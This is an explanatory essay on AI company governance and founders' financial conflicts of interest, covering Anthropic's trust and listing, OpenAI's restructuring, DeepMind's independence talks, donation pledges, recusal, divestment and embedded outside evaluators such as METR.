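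The trust's power has not yet been tested in public. No trustee is known to have objected when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and there is no public record of the trust overruling the founders. The founders may have listened to the trustees all along, or the trustees may never have pressed them hard.

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds little to the trust. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to consider the people it affects, but those people's interest in its stated purpose does not create a duty to them. A family harmed by a reckless product could bring an ordinary injury claim but could not sue the directors for neglecting the interests of humanity.

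Only shareholders can bring that lawsuit, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The shareholders would probably lose anyway, because Delaware courts accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike in good faith.

Under the statute, since 2020, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit. Thompson's definition would count this as a conflict, because the shares are a secondary interest in a decision where the public is the other party. The rule is convenient for companies that pay their directors in stock, but it removes one of the few grounds on which a court might look closely at directors' choices.

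Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to put safety first, since shareholders have little ground to object when directors follow the law. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that even this protection is nearly redundant, because courts already let directors of ordinary companies consider the interests of people other than shareholders. OpenAI's conditions are stronger on paper than Anthropic's charter, because a public official can enforce them. OpenAI must also report publicly on its mission every year, while the statute requires only a report to shareholders every two years.

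### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders sought independence after they had sold the company. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never publicly named the members. They then negotiated for years over a new legal structure, which at one point resembled a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology.

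The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the month before. Google had good reason to refuse, since DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and the parent company wrote off a loan to it of about £1.1 billion. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined group.

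The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted the company and they could still refuse. Afterwards their only leverage was their importance to Google, which kept the talks going but did not get them the terms they wanted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders wrote their safeguards into legal documents before taking most of their investors' money, so later investors had to accept those documents or negotiate changes.

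### Drift and informal power

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who both signed *Not for Private Gain*, coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a buyer offers $110 for shares that trade at $100, intending to raise profits by doing something harmful. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company might gladly give up the extra $10 per share to stop the harm, but her refusal would almost certainly change nothing, so she sells. If most shareholders reason as she does, the buyer wins, and directors who fear such an offer may do the harmful thing first.

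Hart and Zingales suggest taking power from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this overlooks the pressure from "superstakeholders", who are employees with equity and technology companies that supply both money and computing power. They stand to profit from the AI company's growth, and the company can't operate without them.

The thesis fits OpenAI's history well. Staff and Microsoft defeated the board in 2023, and investors got the profit caps removed by threatening to withdraw their money. The record since then is more mixed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands at some risk to its business, and hundreds of its employees, most of whom presumably own equity, signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI down. The kind of employee pressure that made OpenAI take back its chief executive could also make a company delay a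 model.

The prediction that a company will drift from its mission is also hard to disprove. Anyone who believes it can count broken promises, such as Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge, as confirmation and dismiss restraint that hurts the business as temporary. To make the prediction testable, its proponents would have to specify which commitments will fail and by when.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues more broadly against relying on such structures. Whoever controls a start-up's money, computing power or expertise has influence over it, whatever its charter says. Even overseers who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Honest overseers may also be worse than insiders at recognising danger, because they know less about the technology and may not understand a test result.

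Weiss doubts that profit caps help either. A company like Microsoft may invest to get early access to technology or to sell computing power, and a cap on the profit from its shares doesn't limit those gains. He adds that investors with capped profits have less to gain from plans that pay off later, which can include higher safety standards.

That last effect could go in either direction. If a risky launch has an even chance of earning an investor $1,000 or nothing, and a careful one is certain to earn $200, an investor without a cap prefers the risky launch, which is worth $500 on average. With a cap of $150, the risky launch is worth $75 on average and the careful one $150, so the investor prefers the careful one. A cap therefore discourages gambling with the company's survival, even if it also discourages patience.

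Weiss also warns that unusual structures may deter the investors and staff that responsible developers need. There is little sign of this at the top of the industry, where Anthropic raised $141 billion with its trust in place before listing. A small start-up with less to offer might find investors harder to persuade.

Legal control failed in November 2023, but in 2025 OpenAI's legal form decided the outcome. Its management and several of its investors wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and they had the money, the staff and the technology on their side. They had to compromise because OpenAI was legally a charity, which meant two state attorneys general could go to court. Unlike the old board, the attorneys general could use their legal right with little risk to themselves, because they didn't need OpenAI's shares to rise or its researchers to stay. They have no comparable right over a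 company without a charity in its structure, such as Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors more easily once its stock is listed. Before Anthropic's listing, shareholders needed a combined 2% of the company to sue, a stake worth about $22 billion at the offering price. Now they need only $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at that price, which a charity or a few wealthy critics could afford. Courts still defer to directors, but even an unsuccessful lawsuit can reveal internal documents.

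Listed companies also have to disclose more than private ones. They publish quarterly accounts, warn investors about serious risks and report important events within days, and investors can sue if these statements mislead them. But the rules are meant to protect investors, so they require a company to reveal a danger only when it might affect the share price.

Anthropic's founders have enough votes to block a takeover, so the hostile buyer that Hart and Zingales originally worried about poses little threat there. Pressure on the company is more likely to come through its share price. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive and the shares fell by 20%, employees would lose about $54 billion of the more than $270 billion in stock awards they held after the first day of trading.

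OpenAI's conditions would still apply if the company went public. The Foundation could refuse to let new shares vote in the company's board elections. Stock exchanges usually require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one shareholder controls board elections. California's memorandum requires an independent majority anyway, though it lets the company's own board judge who is independent.

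### Cases that would test the safeguards

The best evidence that these structures can bind a company would be a dispute that the overseers won. If OpenAI's safety committee stopped a release that Altman wanted, and he and the staff accepted the decision while competitors went ahead, Weissman's charge that the nonprofit's control is illusory would be hard to maintain. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing public shows that the committee forced that decision on an unwilling management. The minutes of the committee's meetings would show whether it did, and California's attorney general can ask about them at his regular meetings with the company.

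At Anthropic, the equivalent would be the trust replacing a director over a safety decision and having its choice stand. If shareholders voted to weaken the trust soon afterwards, that would prove the critics right. Meanwhile, researchers could compare how often each company's overseers delay or change a launch, if the companies published those decisions and the reasons for them.

A court could settle part of the legal question. If an appeal court revived Musk's claims, or an attorney general sued over a broken condition, a judge would have to decide how far a charity may go in turning itself into a business. The ruling would come too late to restore OpenAI's original structure, but future founders would learn from it whether a promise to donors can bind them.

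## What founders can do about their conflicts of interest

A founder can reduce her own conflict of interest without a new charter by disclosing her shares, promising to give them away, selling them, or letting someone without shares make the decision. The easiest of these steps leave most of the conflict in place, while the most effective require her to give up money or power, which few founders have been willing to do.

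### Disclosure

If a founder discloses her stake, other people can take it into account when they judge what she says. Disclosure is easy for her because she keeps the same shares and the same power. Anthropic's prospectus listed the exact number of shares each founder held, so anyone can work out how much Dario Amodei would lose if the price fell.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close gave them suggestions. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid more for higher guesses suggested an average of $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice,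 but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than those who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt that people who had been fairly warned could look after themselves. A founder who has disclosed her stake might likewise feel free to argue harder for a launch.

Later experiments qualify this result. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure requirement could help with a new director deciding whether to accept stock, but a founder with $24 billion of shares already has the conflict. In 2013 Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because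 rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Employees in a meeting with a founder may feel the same pressure, so it would help if they gave their views on a launch in writing before she gave hers.

Holden Karnofsky disclosed more about his conflict of interest than most people in AI do, but the conflict still grew. In 2023 he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was exploring safety standards for AI companies. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and also owned shares in OpenAI. Karnofsky said that he regularly mentioned these ties at the start of meetings, and that he might limit himself to giving advice or leave the field. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his work has included its policy on managing dangerous models. Financial Express reports that Amodei's disclosed holding now includes her husband's stock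 options and other awards.

### Donation pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has promised to give 80% of their shares to charity. Dario Amodei made the promise public in an essay in January 2026, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. At least one co-founder had made the pledge by 2023, when Karnofsky mentioned that his wife, one of the seven, had done so. The seven pledges are worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

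The pledges don't bind the founders. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Anthropic calls them voluntary and revocable in its prospectus. The founders haven't set a timetable or named the recipients. They may also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity, where donors recommend how the money is given out. American law sets no deadline for these funds to pay out, so a founder could keep her promise in full while the money sat in the fund for years.

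Little of the money has visibly moved so far. Financial Express notes that donor-advised funds hold about 4.6 million shares, worth about $384 million at the offering price, that Dario Amodei still votes. If he donated all of them, he has given away roughly 2% of his stake and the income from those shares, but kept the votes. KSL reported around the time of the listing that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks.

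Donors can choose to make a pledge legally binding. One Anthropic employee has described doing this with half his equity, the most the company would match. The founders could do the same, but they would then be unable to change their minds.

Even a binding pledge wouldn't change the highest accident risk that a founder would accept for money, because it shrinks her gain and her loss equally, as any smaller stake would. Suppose the founder in the invented launch example has to give away 80% of her shares and cares only about what she keeps. Her gain falls from $400 million to $80 million and her loss from $20 billion to $4 billion:

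0.08 / (0.08 + 4) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 20) = 2.0%

But the pledge does weaken her financial incentive to launch. At a true accident risk of 1.5%, launching earns her an average of $19 million instead of $94 million. Less concern for the public would therefore be enough to stop her. She would now hold back if she minded a public loss of $1,000 as much as losing 53 cents of her own money, compared with $2.64 without the pledge.

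Suppose each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, and she still has $280 million outside the company. The pledge then even raises her limit, from 0.45% to about 0.67%, because she has less to lose in an accident.

A founder who cares about her chosen charities may not feel that she has given anything up. The pledged shares in the example are worth $16 billion. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its most effective programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so the shares could save about 3 million lives if such programmes could use that much money. It is easier for a founder to talk herself into a risky launch to save 3 million people than to increase her own wealth. Deciding whom to help would also give her a kind of power.

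Anthropic has a separate plan to put 5% of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to KSL. This would spread the gains more widely, but it would hardly change the founders' reasons to want a higher share price.

### Cash pay for people who judge risk

A company could pay the people who assess its models' dangers in cash instead of shares, so that they wouldn't lose money by reporting a problem. This would make the evidence a founder receives less biased, though she would still own shares when she decided how to act on it.

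The extra cash would be affordable. A mid-level researcher at a leading AI company receives about $600,000 a year in stock, according to a rough estimate from one online discussion. Replacing that stock with cash for 100 people would cost $60 million a year, which is very little for a company as rich as Anthropic. Fairness is a bigger obstacle. If the shares multiplied in value, colleagues who made the models more powerful would become far richer than those who checked them, and good researchers might avoid the safety jobs.

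The company would also have to decide who counts as judging risk. When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic thought someone who helps shape Claude's values shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real, and said it was greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually, because he could donate some of it and he valued the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He planned to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

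Another Anthropic employee argued that his shares hardly affected him. He had never noticed himself thinking about them when he pushed for something that would cost the company money, and he believed his friends and colleagues biased him much more. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The survey of trainee doctors supports the critic. And if a workplace already biases its staff, that is a poor reason to add a financial bias.

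The employee's better argument was that he expected his colleagues to donate far more than he could, to causes he also supported. Giving up his own shares would therefore remove only about 1% of his charitable reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. If many staff feel this way, paying a few of them in cash would remove less of the conflict than it seems to.

There is also a case for letting safety staff own shares. A researcher who asks for a delay can then tell colleagues that it will cost her money too, which may persuade them. Outsiders are harder to convince this way, because many suspect that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to make the products sound impressive.

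Carlsmith also pointed out that unless companies change how they pay people, safety staff can avoid the conflict only by volunteering for a large pay cut, while the executives who overrule them keep their shares.

### Recusal

A founder who recuses herself keeps her shares but gives up her say in one decision. This works for narrow conflicts. For example, OpenAI could find people with no stake in Helion to negotiate with the company, although Altman had already recommended it.

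A model release affects the value of shares held by almost everyone senior enough to decide on it. Anthropic's seven founders have nearly identical stakes, so if one stepped aside for another, the replacement would have the same conflict of interest. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, also holds about 9.5 million shares, mostly as options, according to Financial Express.

The independent directors have much less at stake. Reed Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, a small amount for a co-founder of Netflix. But a donor-advised fund he set up said it might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He no longer owns the money in the fund, so a loss wouldn't make him poorer, but it would reduce what he could direct to charity.

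Recusal deprives the company of the judgement of the people who know most about its models. A founder could reduce that loss by answering the directors' questions and leaving before they vote. However, the directors would still know what she wanted, and so would every employee whose career depends on her. A chief executive who did this for every important model would also give up much of her job.

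### Divestment

A founder who sells all her shares has no direct financial interest in a launch. The American government requires something close to this of its senior officials. A federal official commits a crime if he takes part in a decision that affects his own finances, unless he has an exemption. Henry Paulson, who ran Goldman Sachs, sold about $500 million of its shares when he became treasury secretary in 2006.

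A special rule lets officials like Paulson postpone capital gains tax if they put the proceeds of a sale into government bonds or diversified funds, but it doesn't cover AI founders. A founder living in California who sold $24 billion of stock that had cost her almost nothing would owe about 37% of it in tax, or nearly $9 billion. Congress could extend the rule to founders. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner, wouldn't help until the trustee had sold the shares, because the founder would know the trust held them.

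Anthropic's founders also can't sell their shares until their lock-up ends. If all seven then sold everything to remove their conflict of interest, they would fall below the 2% holding they need to keep their 50.1% of the votes. The company could let them keep those votes by tying them to continued service instead of shares.

Selling their shares wouldn't stop founders from wanting to be first. It would also remove their fear of losing money in an accident, which is the best argument for their owning shares.

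### Evaluators inside the company

According to Wagman (2026), Amodei has said that AI leaders, himself included, shouldn't be the ones who decide the technology's future. In September 2026 he proposed a way to let outsiders see more of what those leaders decide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more powerful group of agents might do.

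He set out three steps. First, every leading AI company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others need companies or governments to act together. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Altman replied on X that "we will do the same" and promised more information soon.

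On 15 October, Anthropic began hosting six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak, because evaluators may also work with its competitors.

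METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto it. Amodei had promised that the company would have no editorial control over what METR published, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The October terms are slightly weaker, since Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks a deletion was unjustified, but it can't reveal what was deleted.

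These terms are better than the companies first seemed willing to give. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Six people may be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it had employee-level access, and the results suggest that it is willing to disagree in public. It questioned the method behind one report but accepted the conclusion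 that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The founders still make the decision under all of these measures. The evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but they can't stop Anthropic from releasing it.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluators

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A regulator chooses the examiners and can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself.

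The auditors in the White House accord of 29 September are even less like bank examiners. Each of the six companies that signed agreed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check its safeguards, and to have a board committee make sure any problems get fixed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no standard way of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

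| | Who selects them | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that relies mostly on donations | Anthropic, since no law requires it to keep them | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | No |
| Bank examiners | A regulator | The regulator, partly from fees it charges banks | The regulator | The regulator can order a bank to stop unsafe practices |

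An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much these arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely state that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about AI risk.

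Anthropic requires METR to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That makes METR more independent than Gujarat's ordinary auditors were, but it still needs the company's goodwill to keep its access. If the founders gave much of the $112 billion to AI safety nonprofits, some of the organisations best able to judge Anthropic would depend on the founders' money.

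Anthropic has proposed something closer to the Gujarat system. Large developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The critic Nathan Calvin, as relayed by thezvi, objected that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. An evaluator the company can't choose or dismiss would give the public better information, but somebody also needs the power to act on it.

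### One release decision

Suppose the founder in the launch example has a model with a 1.5% accident risk, but she honestly believes the risk is 0.75%. If she were right, the public would gain an average of $2.2 billion from the launch, so she thinks she is serving the public by going ahead. At the true risk, the public would lose an average of $35.6 billion.

The founder first reminds the board that she owns $20 billion of stock. The directors now know that she may be biased, but not by how much or in which part of her argument. She then signs a binding pledge to give away 80% of her shares. She now has less to gain personally, but she still believes the risk is 0.75%, and she has begun to think about what her foundation could do with the money.

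Next, the company pays its risk team in cash, and the team reports a risk of 1.5%. This is the first step that corrects her mistake, provided she accepts the report. She could instead keep asking for more tests until one gave the result she hoped for.

So she leaves the decision to an outside director who owns $780,000 of stock. If he thought only about money, he would accept the same 2.0% risk as she would. But at the true risk he gains an average of $3,700 by launching, and few people would impose a $35.6 billion loss on the public for that. If he sold his shares, he would gain nothing from launching. He might still launch, because a competitor is about to and the staff, who own billions of dollars of stock, are impatient.

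Evaluators inside the company could publish the 1.5% figure, which would force him to defend the launch in public. But they might finish their report too late, or need information about the model's design that the company won't share with them.

A public agency with the power to block the model could apply the public's limit of 0.8% and stop the launch. But its officials would have a different bias, because people blame regulators more for accidents than for delayed benefits. The officials might also block a model with a risk of 0.5%, and the public would lose an average gain of $14.8 billion. If the government owned 5% of the company, their employer would also profit from a successful launch.
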